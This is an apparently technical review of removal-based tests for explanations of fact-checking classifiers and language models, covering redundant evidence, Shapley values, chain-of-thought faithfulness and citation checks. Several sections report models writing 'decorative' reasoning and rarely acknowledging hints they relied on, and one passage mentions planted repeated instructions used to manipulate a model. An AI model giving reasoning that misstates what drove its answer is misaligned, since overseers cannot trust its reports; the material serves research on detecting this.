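A classifier may need both "mRNA, does not enter, cell nucleus" and "cell nucleus, contains, DNA" to reject the claim. Suppose its probability of rejecting the claim is 0.90 with both facts and 0.50 if either or both are missing. Removing one fact at a time makes each seem to be worth 0.40. These scores add up to 0.80, twice the drop from removing both facts, because the sum counts the same loss twice.

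The Shapley values are 0.20 each. That is a fair division, but it is almost the same result as the 0.21 and 0.19 above, where the facts could replace each other. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish the two situations. A simple subtraction can:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{joint drop} - \text{sum of the separate drops}$$

For the redundant facts this is 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22, and for the facts that need each other it is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) compares search components using a related quantity from information theory, which is also positive for redundancy and negative for synergy, meaning information available only from the combination.

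Dependent pieces can also make a removal unrealistic. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe a model that predicts income from census records. Changing only a man's marital status can change the prediction, which suggests that the model relies on it. But his record also lists him as a husband, and the data contain no unmarried husbands. Once they add the rule that husbands are married, they can drop marital status from the explanation, because the relationship field already implies it.

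Yu and colleagues also describe a connection between a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction and a smallest set whose change can flip it. Every set of one kind shares at least one feature with every set of the other. Applied to facts, this means that if either of two facts is enough for the verdict, you have to remove both to flip it, but if the verdict needs both, removing one will do. They prove their sets correct for models they can translate into logic, whereas a removal test on a neural network only covers the subsets you try removing.

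### Which method answers which question

| Method | Question | Redundant pair | Pair that works only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | What changes if only this piece is missing? | 0.10 and 0.08 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Cumulative | How far has the verdict fallen at this point in the ranking? | 0.10, then 0.40 | 0.40, then 0.40 |
| Group | How much did the verdict depend on these pieces together? | 0.40 | 0.40 |
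| Shapley | What is each piece's share of the total drop? | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.20 and 0.20 |

One-at-a-time removal can miss what produced a verdict, because an exact copy of a decisive fact can bring both scores down to zero.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) want copies to score zero. Their method, RISE, scores each piece by the information it adds about the output beyond what the other pieces provide. They argue that repetition shouldn't make a piece seem more important, especially when someone has planted repeated instructions in a document to manipulate a model. That aim is reasonable, but RISE also takes credit away from the original.

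The paper's illustration conflicts with its formal result on duplicates. In the illustration, two people tell someone to turn left, and the paper says the explanation should credit the first speaker and give the second almost nothing. Under the formal result, both would get zero. The paper also states that adding a redundant piece leaves the scores of the existing pieces unchanged, which can't be true if the new piece is a copy of a decisive one.

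Misreading a zero can lead to the wrong conclusion about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a one-at-a-time method to separate support in the supplied text from knowledge the model learned in training. The adapted method converts the positive drops into shares and assigns a piece to training if its share is below average. Two copies of a decisive fact could both be assigned to training, even though the model got the fact from the text.

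A copy that the model learned in training is harder to deal with, because you can't remove it from the input.

Copies can also distort the cumulative loss. Suppose an explanation lists five facts, of which two are copies of each other and three are irrelevant. Removing both copies lowers the probability by 0.40, but removing only one has no effect. If the copies are ranked first and second, the cumulative drops after each removal are 0, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, which average 0.32. If they are ranked first and last, only the final drop is above zero, and the average is 0.08. Treating the copies as one piece, at the position of the higher one, gives 0.40 for both rankings.

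To form the groups:

1. Before looking at any removal scores, group facts that repeat each other, imply each other or form a chain. Otherwise you may end up choosing whichever groups give the largest drops.
2. Test the remaining pairs for interactions if you can afford it. Five facts have 10 pairs, and twenty have 190.
3. Keep one fact at a time and remove the rest. This can reveal three or more copies, which a test of pairs would miss because one copy always remains.
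4. Remove each group as a unit, and report its size next to the drop.

Removing copies as a group can't show which one the classifier used. The group's score is the same whether the classifier relied on the copy the explanation cites or on another.

### Random triples can work as well as chosen ones

When facts are redundant enough, even a random selection of them can preserve most of an output. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, where language models proposed solutions to 100 battery science problems. Each problem came with 15 to 18 triples about things like the cause of a failure, a possible fix and its mechanism.

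They ranked the triples with a simple formula that mostly rewards words shared with the problem statement. They then either kept only the top one, two, four or eight triples or removed only those. For each new hypothesis, they measured how much its meaning differed from the one the model wrote with the full graph, where 0 means no difference.

Keeping more of the top triples brought the hypotheses closer to the original, and removing them caused increasing disruption. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, they also tried keeping random triples from the same graph:

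| Triples kept | Llama, top-ranked | Llama, random | Mistral, top-ranked | Mistral, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.382 | 0.397 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.356 | 0.381 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 0.341 | 0.305 | 0.332 | 0.249 |
| 8 | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.117 | 0.108 |

Sourav and colleagues say random subsets sometimes match or beat their ranking. In this table, random triples did better all eight times, although some margins are negligible and the comparison covers only 30 problems.

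Redundancy would explain why random triples do so well. If one of 16 triples is decisive, a random eight will include it half the time. If there are two such triples and either one is enough, a random eight will include at least one of them 77% of the time. With four, this rises to 96%.

It doesn't explain why the ranking did worse than chance. One likely reason is that the formula favours triples whose words are already in the problem statement. Those triples repeat information already in the model's input, while a random triple is more likely to add something new.

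A triple's position in the graph did not predict its importance any better. Sourav and colleagues compared removing "bridge" triples, which connect major parts of the graph, with removing random ones. Removing bridge triples had less effect on all three models they tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the distance was 0.075 for bridge triples and 0.094 for random ones.

Small differences in this study should be read with caution because its check for random variation is weaker than the reported ratio suggests. For Llama, the paper measures how many supplied entities the output mentions and reports that this differed 18 times as much between graph conditions as between repeated outputs under the same condition. But one of the conditions had no graph and scored zero by definition. The other conditions' averages range only from 0.857 to 0.910, a gap about as large as the typical variation between repeated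 outputs (0.050).

The results apply only partly to misinformation. A hypothesis is free text, so the distance also includes changes that wouldn't affect a verdict. The ranking was a guess at relevance, not an explanation of what the models used, so the study doesn't rule out that attention or LIME would do better than chance. The calculation about redundancy still applies, since a graph with many facts about the same vaccine could easily contain four that support the same verdict. If a graph had only one decisive fact, random selection would often miss it.

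### When a verdict survives the loss of needed evidence

Redundancy is only one reason why a verdict might stay the same after a removal. The annotations in Atanasova and colleagues' study of omitted evidence help to separate the reasons. With the full evidence, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another model of that generation, had labelled every claim correctly. In 1,000 of the cases, all three still treated the shortened evidence as sufficient. The annotators judged that:

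- in 524 cases, the removed text was irrelevant to the claim;
- in 46, the remaining evidence repeated it;
- in 430, the remaining evidence was no longer enough to settle the claim.

Repetition in the evidence therefore accounts for fewer than 5% of these cases. It would probably be more common in web search results, because the datasets supplied carefully selected evidence, and 87% of FEVER's claims had only one sentence of evidence.

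The 430 failures are more worrying. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models used patterns in the claims or knowledge from their original training. They found some support for the first possibility on HoVer, a dataset whose claims require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. Given only the claim, BERT classified the information as sufficient in 36% of the test cases, RoBERTa in 23% and ALBERT in 14%.

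When all three models switched to "not enough information", the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases, so such a switch was strong evidence that something necessary was missing. An unchanged verdict was only weak evidence that the remaining information was sufficient.

The models did much better when all the evidence was wrong. Atanasova and colleagues replaced each claim's evidence with similar-looking evidence for another claim, and the models classified it as insufficient 82% to 85% of the time on FEVER. They warn against comparing this directly with the omission test, which used a different mix of cases. Still, the results suggest that a verifier can respond to its evidence as a whole but fail to detect that one necessary part is missing.

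Newer models haven't solved this. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to answer rather than abstain when the context was insufficient. It also notes that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* cites work showing that scoring each passage separately can't detect a missing step in a chain of evidence.

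The models in Atanasova and colleagues' study had particular difficulty with claims that need several connected facts. Among 200 HoVer cases where removing a whole sentence changed none of the three models' verdicts, annotators judged that 156 no longer had enough evidence. For such claims, you can remove each fact in the chain separately and check whether the verdict's probability falls about as far as when you remove the whole chain. If removing a necessary fact barely changes the probability, and nothing else in the input repeats that fact, the classifier probably didn't follow the chain that its explanation presents.

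## Test explanations written by language models

Suppose a language model reads the DNA post and writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict (an invented example, like all the numbers attached to it):

1. The post claims that a COVID-19 vaccine changes human DNA.
2. Nearly all human DNA is in the cell nucleus.
3. The vaccine's mRNA doesn't enter the nucleus.
4. The vaccine therefore can't change DNA, so the post is misleading.

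To test step 3, you give the model the post and its own reasoning without that sentence, then ask for the verdict again. The probability will probably barely change, because step 4 still contains the answer and the model can copy it. You get a clearer result if you take out the conclusion as well:

| Reasoning the model receives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 4 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
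| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The two models look alike if you delete only step 3. Once step 4 is deleted, deleting step 3 as well lowers Model A's probability from 0.92 to 0.55 and Model B's by only 0.01. Model B gives nearly the same verdict with no reasoning, so its verdict probably comes from the post and from what it learned in training.

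Written explanations raise two further problems. A model may write the explanation after it has produced a verdict, and the model that scores a removal may not be the one that wrote the explanation.

### Text that comes after the decision

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it can still read the post while answering, so it can ignore that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning sufficient if it could determine the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Both models above wrote sufficient reasoning, since a reader could work out the verdict from it, but only Model A's reasoning was necessary.

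Removing steps can test only the reasons a model wrote down. Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, calls an explanation unsound if it cites factors that didn't influence the output, and incomplete if it leaves out factors that did. Deleting a step can expose an unsound explanation, but finding an incomplete one requires changing the input. For example, you can put the post's capital letters into lower case and check whether the verdict changes even though the reasoning never mentions capitalization.

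The AI company Anthropic has used a test of this kind, in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes cases that failed the hint test, replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer shows that the text mattered, but not that it was complete, because the hint and the written steps could both have influenced the answer.

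If you change the input and let the model write new reasoning, you also need to know how much the reasoning varies by chance. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt, and they reran the 354 original prompts to measure this variation. Over 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.215.

Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, studied a system that answers questions about images and then writes an explanation. Its explanation generator could see the question and the predicted answer, so it could produce sensible text from those alone. Ambsdorf removed these inputs, which forced the generator to use features from the part of the system that had answered the question. One faithfulness score rose for the language side of one dataset, but not for the images or for a second dataset.

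### An early test on pieces of knowledge

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) presents RExC, a system that writes its explanation before it predicts. RExC selects important parts of the input and uses them to generate snippets of background knowledge, such as "bicycle race requires bikes". It then picks the relevant snippets, writes an explanation from them, and predicts from the explanation and the original input.

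To test the snippets, they removed the selected ones, retrained the system and measured how far accuracy fell. They also retrained it on the selected snippets alone. Unlike many removal studies, theirs included a random baseline:

| Dataset | Drop without selected snippets | Drop without random snippets | Drop with only selected snippets | Drop with only random snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
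| e-SNLI | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| COSe | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| VCR | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The selected snippets did better than random ones in every comparison. The size of the drops is harder to explain. RExC scored 97.2% on ComVE, where the task is to spot a sentence that defies common sense, so a drop of 56 percentage points leaves about 41%. But a version of RExC that didn't select input parts and snippets scored 96.0%, and retraining should have let the system learn to work similarly. The leftover snippets may have led to wrong answers, or the retraining may have been ineffective. Either would make the drops a poor measure of how much RExC normally relies on its snippets.

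None of the five tasks involves misinformation, and the test has the usual drawback of retraining, which is that it examines a new model.

### Cutting reasoning short

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model used its chain of thought to reach its answer. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice datasets, cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer as with the full text.

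The area over the curve summarises the results and is roughly the average share of answers that change. It is a cumulative loss that counts changed answers as sentences are removed from last to first, instead of by importance. One advantage of this order is that the conclusion is removed first.

In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. One algebra problem said that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

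Here are five of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Area over the curve, cut short | Area over the curve, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

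The model got 96% of ARC Easy questions right without any reasoning, so it hardly needed it. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but corrected about as many as it made wrong, so you can't use accuracy to measure how much the reasoning affects the answers.

On all eight datasets, adding mistakes to the reasoning had a larger effect than cutting it short. This makes sense because a mistake replaces a correct step with misleading information. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more text to process. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on the reasoning they wrote.

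These results are for models from 2023. Lanham and colleagues also present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that the reasoning is faithful.

### Whether newer models use their steps

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes removing reasoning steps, which tests whether a model needs them, from inserting an error, which tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A capable model might not need step 3 to reject the DNA post, yet still follow a corrupted step 3 to the wrong verdict.

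*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes error insertion more precise by choosing edits that should lead to a particular new answer. Garbled text can push a model towards any answer, so a switch to the predicted answer is better evidence that the model used the content. This helps less with misinformation classifiers that have only two labels, because any changed verdict must be the predicted one.

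In the largest of the recent comparisons described here, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one reasoning sentence at a time. They also gave the models single sentences and checked whether one was enough for the original answer. These are some of their results for sentiment, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and for school-level maths:

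| Model | Sentiment: steps whose removal changes the answer | Sentiment: steps that are enough alone | Maths: steps whose removal changes the answer | Maths: steps that are enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
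| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

They conclude that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Grok-4 mostly write decorative reasoning, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason genuinely. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for good answers.

The o4-mini results look suspicious. Sentiment has only two answers, so a model that guessed at random would return its original answer about half the time. With a single step, o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time. Shuffling its sentences changed the sentiment answer 91% of the time, but reordering a model's reasons is unlikely to switch its answer from "positive" to "negative". More likely, many of the altered prompts produced no usable answer, and the test counted these as changes.

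A similar problem affects their claim that Kimi-K2.5 can't function without reasoning. Guessing would get about half the reviews right, but the model's accuracy on sentiment without reasoning was 3%, and 0% with prompts that specified the format more strictly.

The low scores don't necessarily mean that a model ignored its reasoning either. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all said the review was negative, so removing one leaves four that still say so. The paper's introductory example is a medical diagnosis with 11 steps, the last of which names the disease. Deleting an earlier step is unlikely to change the answer unless the tester also removes the last one.

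The explanation about training is partly circular. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it by its behaviour, which the training was supposed to explain. Nemotron-Ultra, which they also list as lacking this training, reached 88.7% on maths.

The experiment with artificial tasks is more useful for choosing test claims. When a review contained a single cue, removing a reasoning step changed the answer 3% to 18% of the time for three models with "decorative" reasoning. When a review contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the answer changed 28% to 35% of the time. A removal test on misinformation may therefore be more informative for posts that mix true and false statements than for obvious hoaxes.

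Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary raised its average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions, discards everything after them, and tests where in the chain the corruption has an effect. It only uses questions that the model answered correctly. For a misinformation classifier, you would also want to know which step led to a wrong verdict.

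None of these edits removes what a model learned in training. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a method that instead changes the model's weights so that it unlearns the content of a reasoning step. In one of its examples, unlearning most of the steps lowered the probability of the original answer, but unlearning one background step raised it. The drawback is that the model being tested then differs slightly from the one that wrote the explanation.

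### LonsRex and the choice of reader

Wang and colleagues apply step removal to misinformation in LonsRex, a system that selects good explanations for training small models. Three large Qwen3 models each wrote a verdict and a rationale (written reasoning) for 316,000 fact-checked claims. LonsRex scored the 948,000 rationales and kept about 200,000, which the researchers used to train models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters.

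A step's contribution is how much the verdict's log probability falls (equivalently, how much the log loss rises) when only that step is removed. It is negative if the verdict becomes more probable without the step. For example, if removing step 3 of the DNA explanation raises the verdict's probability from 0.90 to 0.93, the step's contribution is −0.03.

In rationales that reached the correct verdict, an average of 42.85% of the steps had a negative contribution. The researchers conclude that even correct rationales contain many useless or harmful steps. But most contributions were close to zero, and if a step has no real effect, small fluctuations will make its contribution negative about half the time. This is therefore weak evidence of harm, though it fits the conclusion that many steps are useless. The figure was almost the same in rationales with wrong verdicts, 41.55%, so it does little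 to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

These numbers also depend on which model is used to measure them. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B wrote the rationales in this analysis, but the probabilities came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small model that the researchers wanted to train. Suppose the large model needed step 3 to reject the DNA post, but the small model rejects any claim that vaccines change DNA, with or without that step. Removing step 3 would have no effect on the small model, so the step would score zero even though it produced the large model's verdict. Conversely, a step could get a high score because the small model needs a fact that the large model didn't need.

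Choosing training data by what helps the small model is sensible. Models with 4 billion parameters averaged 83.1% accuracy over four test sets after training on the selected rationales, against 75.8% after training on 598,000 rationales filtered only for correct verdicts, which is decent evidence that the selection is useful. Measuring faithfulness, however, would require rerunning each model that wrote rationales on its own text.

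The choice of reader may also have affected a comparison between the models that wrote the rationales. Nearly half of the rationales written by gpt-oss-120b consisted almost entirely of steps with negative contributions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "over-verification", a tendency of reasoning models to check too much and call too many claims fake. That may be right, but the small reader and the other writers are all Qwen models, and a Qwen model may make better use of text written by other Qwen models.

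They also looked for the smallest number of steps that was sufficient for the verdict. They ranked the steps by contribution, kept the top κ, and applied this condition with ε = 0.01:

$$\log P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{claim, top } \kappa \text{ steps}) \geq (1 - \varepsilon) \log P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{claim, all steps})$$

About 2.8% of correct rationales met it with two steps, and about 12.9% within four. The researchers take this to mean that few rationales are sufficient.

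The condition seems to contain a sign error. It requires the selected steps to give a higher probability than the full rationale, though it looks as if it lets them do 1% worse. Log probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by 0.99 moves it closer to zero. If the full rationale gives a probability of 0.90, its log is −0.1054 and the threshold is −0.1043, which corresponds to a probability of 0.901, so even the full rationale would fail.

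If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, 2.8% is the share of rationales in which two steps did slightly better than all the steps together. Changing the factor's sign to make it 1 + ε would lower the threshold to 0.899. That is still very strict, because two steps that gave a probability of 0.89 would count as insufficient, although most people would say they were enough. The low shares may therefore be due to the threshold as much as to the rationales.

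LonsRex's final score has a similar complication, because it favours rationales whose top three steps are not enough on their own. It multiplies a measure of how much the steps contribute by (1 − *s*), where *s* is the log probability with the top three steps minus the log probability with all of them. If the top three give the same probability as the full rationale, the multiplier is 1. If using only the top three lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, *s* is −0.59 and the multiplier is 1.59. The researchers want to discourage padding, but this also penalises a rationale that makes its case in three good steps and adds a harmless fourth.

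A high score doesn't guarantee accurate reasons either. The paper reproduces a real news article that compares coral bleaching damage with an earlier record from 2017. The trained 4-billion-parameter model correctly classified the article as real, but its rationale dated the statistics to 2016 and 2017, which would make the comparison meaningless.

### Whether citations fit the text

Explanations can also cite numbered passages of evidence. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested such citations with a method called citation masking and recovery. One of their claims was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The method works like this:

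1. A language model receives the claim, the verdict "false" and several passages of evidence, and writes an explanation with citations.
2. The researchers choose a passage, such as one stating that Facebook doesn't donate according to shares, and hide its citation mark wherever it appears in the explanation.
3. An annotator reads the passage and the explanation, and marks every sentence that should cite the passage.
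4. The researchers compare these sentences with the ones that originally cited it, and calculate an F1 score.

The study used 100 political claims and explanations written by three models that are now old, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small LLaMA2 model. Five crowd workers judged each explanation. When people had selected the evidence, the average F1 was 0.63 for GPT-4, 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.49 for LLaMA2. When the models selected their own evidence, GPT-4's average rose to 0.74 and the others stayed about the same.

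The researchers then used language models as annotators, which let them test every passage instead of one per claim. GPT-4 judged that only 31% of its own explanations cited their sources accurately throughout, even when people had selected the evidence. This figure depends heavily on the judge. It was 66% when GPT-3.5 judged the same explanations and 19% when a Mistral model did.

The automatic judges also gave higher scores to explanations based on evidence that people had selected, whereas the crowd workers had scored GPT-4's explanations higher when GPT-4 selected the evidence itself. The difference seems to come from the judge, because GPT-4's scores already conflicted with the crowd workers' when both assessed one passage per claim. GPT-4 gave 0.69 for the evidence selected by people and 0.62 for the rest. Xing and colleagues think the difference arose because the automatic test covered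 every passage.

Citation recovery is a reasonable way to catch a sentence that cites the wrong passage. It can't show whether a passage caused the verdict, because the model that wrote the explanation received the verdict as part of its input. The researchers also hid only the citation mark, without removing the passage and asking for a new verdict.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

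In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model relies on the evidence it cites. The model reads a claim and a list of sentences, then gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. They remove the cited sentences and ask again, repeating the process with any new sentences the model cites. If the evidence had supported or refuted the claim, a model that relies on evidence should switch to "not enough information".

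In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the researchers removed the sentence that established this, the model kept its verdict and cited another sentence that didn't support it. The researchers report that current models, used without further training, rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence they receive.

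They measure accuracy in each round and calculate three scores. If *a₀* is the accuracy before any removal and *aᵣ* is the accuracy in round *r*, out of *R* rounds:

$$\text{immediate response} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0} \qquad \text{final response} = 1 - \frac{a_R}{a_0} \qquad \text{cumulative response} = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

(The names here are simplified.) For all three, higher is supposed to mean that the verdicts depend more on the evidence. But the cumulative score doesn't divide by the original accuracy, so it also rewards models for being wrong from the start. Here are three invented verifiers:

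| Verifier | Accuracy before removal | After rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Immediate | Final | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its evidence | 0.90 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Mostly ignores it | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Ignores it and is often wrong | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Removals never affect the last verifier, but its cumulative score is well above the second one's. Dividing each *aᵣ* by *a₀* would fix this.

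A verdict may also survive several rounds for reasons that don't count against the model's explanations. The remaining sentences may still support it, since the annotations in datasets such as FEVER include enough evidence to settle a claim but not necessarily all of it. If the model cites nothing in a round, there is nothing to remove, so the input stays the same in the next round and the verdict probably does too.

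Deng and colleagues compared a model's most active neurons when it checked claims with evidence and when it had to rely on memory, and found an overlap of 73.3%. They interpret the neurons active only in the second case as a sign of remembered knowledge. This is weak evidence, because removing the list of evidence sentences changes the input a lot and would activate some different neurons anyway.

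Their remedy is a training method called REAL. It shows a model each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the correct verdict, and once without the relevant sentences and with the answer "not enough information". Since the annotations may miss relevant sentences, three other language models first look for more, and REAL also removes any that most of them identify.

On four fact-checking datasets, models trained with REAL depended more on their evidence than models with standard training. REAL trains models on almost the same kind of removal that the test uses, so some improvement was to be expected. A harder test would give the model evidence that supports the opposite verdict, as in VitaminC, because a model that had only learned to notice missing evidence might not change "supports" to "refutes".

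## Decide whether a score is high

The explanation of the DNA post had a cumulative loss of 0.43, but you can't tell whether that is high without knowing how other orders of the same five facts would score. If you remove the facts in random order many times, the probability of "misleading" might fall by an average of 0.04, 0.10, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.60 after one, two, three, four and five removals (all numbers for this post are invented). Those drops average 0.27, so the explanation's order scores 0.16 higher than the average random order.

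A second classifier also gives the post 0.90, but it still gives 0.80 with no facts. One fact accounts for the whole drop, and the explanation ranks that fact first, so each of the five drops is 0.10, and so is the cumulative loss. No ranking can score above 0.10 here unless removing some of the facts lowers the classifier's output more than removing all of them.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
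|---|---|---|
| Drop with all facts removed | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Explanation's order | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Best order | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Worst order | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The first classifier scores 0.43 and the second 0.10 only because the first depends more on its facts. Someone who saw only the two scores would think that the first had a much better explanation.

### Random order and equal amounts

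Subtracting the random-order baseline removes the part of the score that any removal order would get, including the drop after the last removal and much of the drop that gaps in the input cause by themselves. With five facts, you can calculate the baseline exactly from the 32 runs needed for Shapley values, by averaging the drops over all sets of the same size. For longer lists, about 100 random orders usually give a reasonable estimate.

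Some explanations of fact-checking models don't beat chance, even though that is a low standard. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared explanations that cite single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer spans, using FEVER and a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the cited single tokens always changed more verdicts than removing random tokens, but token pairs based on integrated gradients mostly did worse than random. When they kept only the cited text, token pairs and span pairs both struggled to beat random text on FEVER.

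Sun and colleagues removed the same number of tokens for each kind of explanation, and set that number for each claim by the length of its span explanation. Removing the "top item" from each kind would have been unfair, because an item might be one token or a dozen. Their random baseline matched only the average number of tokens removed over the dataset, and matching the number for each claim would be stricter.

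Removing the same number of pieces doesn't guarantee removing the same amount of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal scores can unfairly penalise some attribution methods for this reason, and corrects for the information each method should be expected to remove. If your pieces are evidence sentences, a simple precaution is to draw random sentences about as long as the cited ones.

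### The best and worst possible orders

A random baseline gives you no ceiling. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show how much the ceiling can vary by using models simple enough to check by hand. Each has four inputs and outputs 1 when all of them are present:

| How the output depends on the inputs | Worst order | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs add 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
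| The inputs add 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Two redundant pairs, worth 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Two pairs that work only together, worth 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A perfect explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one input. The problem is worse in the last two rows, where the worst possible order for the fourth model scores higher than the best possible order for the third. The fourth model would therefore get the higher raw score however good or bad the explanations were.

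Real models differ too. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score between its limits:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

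(The equation in the paper subtracts the best score in the numerator, which would give a perfect ranking 0, but the paper's algorithm uses the version above.) For the DNA post, the first classifier's explanation scores 0.26 / 0.27 = 0.96 and the second's scores 1.00.

Edin and colleagues say an exact search takes one run for every possible order, which is impractical for long inputs. But the classifier's output depends only on which pieces are missing, not on the order of removal, so one run per subset is enough. Twelve pieces have 479 million orders but only 4,096 subsets. For five facts, the 32 runs from the random baseline already cover every subset, so the search needs no further runs.

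For longer inputs they use beam search, which builds an order one piece at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders was enough on four of their five sets of longer texts, but the fifth, news articles from AG News, needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in those articles matter only in combination, which a narrow search would miss.

Normalisation mainly affects comparisons between models. Edin and colleagues measured how well rankings before and after normalisation agreed, where 1 means an identical order. Agreement was between 0.81 and 0.99 for explanation methods, but as low as 0.25 for models. The high agreement for explanation methods makes sense because normalisation can't reorder them on a single claim. It can only change their averages, by giving more weight to claims where the best and worst scores are close together. Raw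 scores are therefore usually enough for comparing explanation methods on one classifier.

A normalised score of 0 means the worst order, not chance. Random order scores just under 0.4 for the first DNA classifier and 0.5 for the second, so the baseline needs to be normalised as well. The second classifier scores a perfect 1.00 even though its facts matter little, so the total drop should appear next to the score. If the best and worst orders differ by only 0.01, dividing by that difference mostly magnifies noise.

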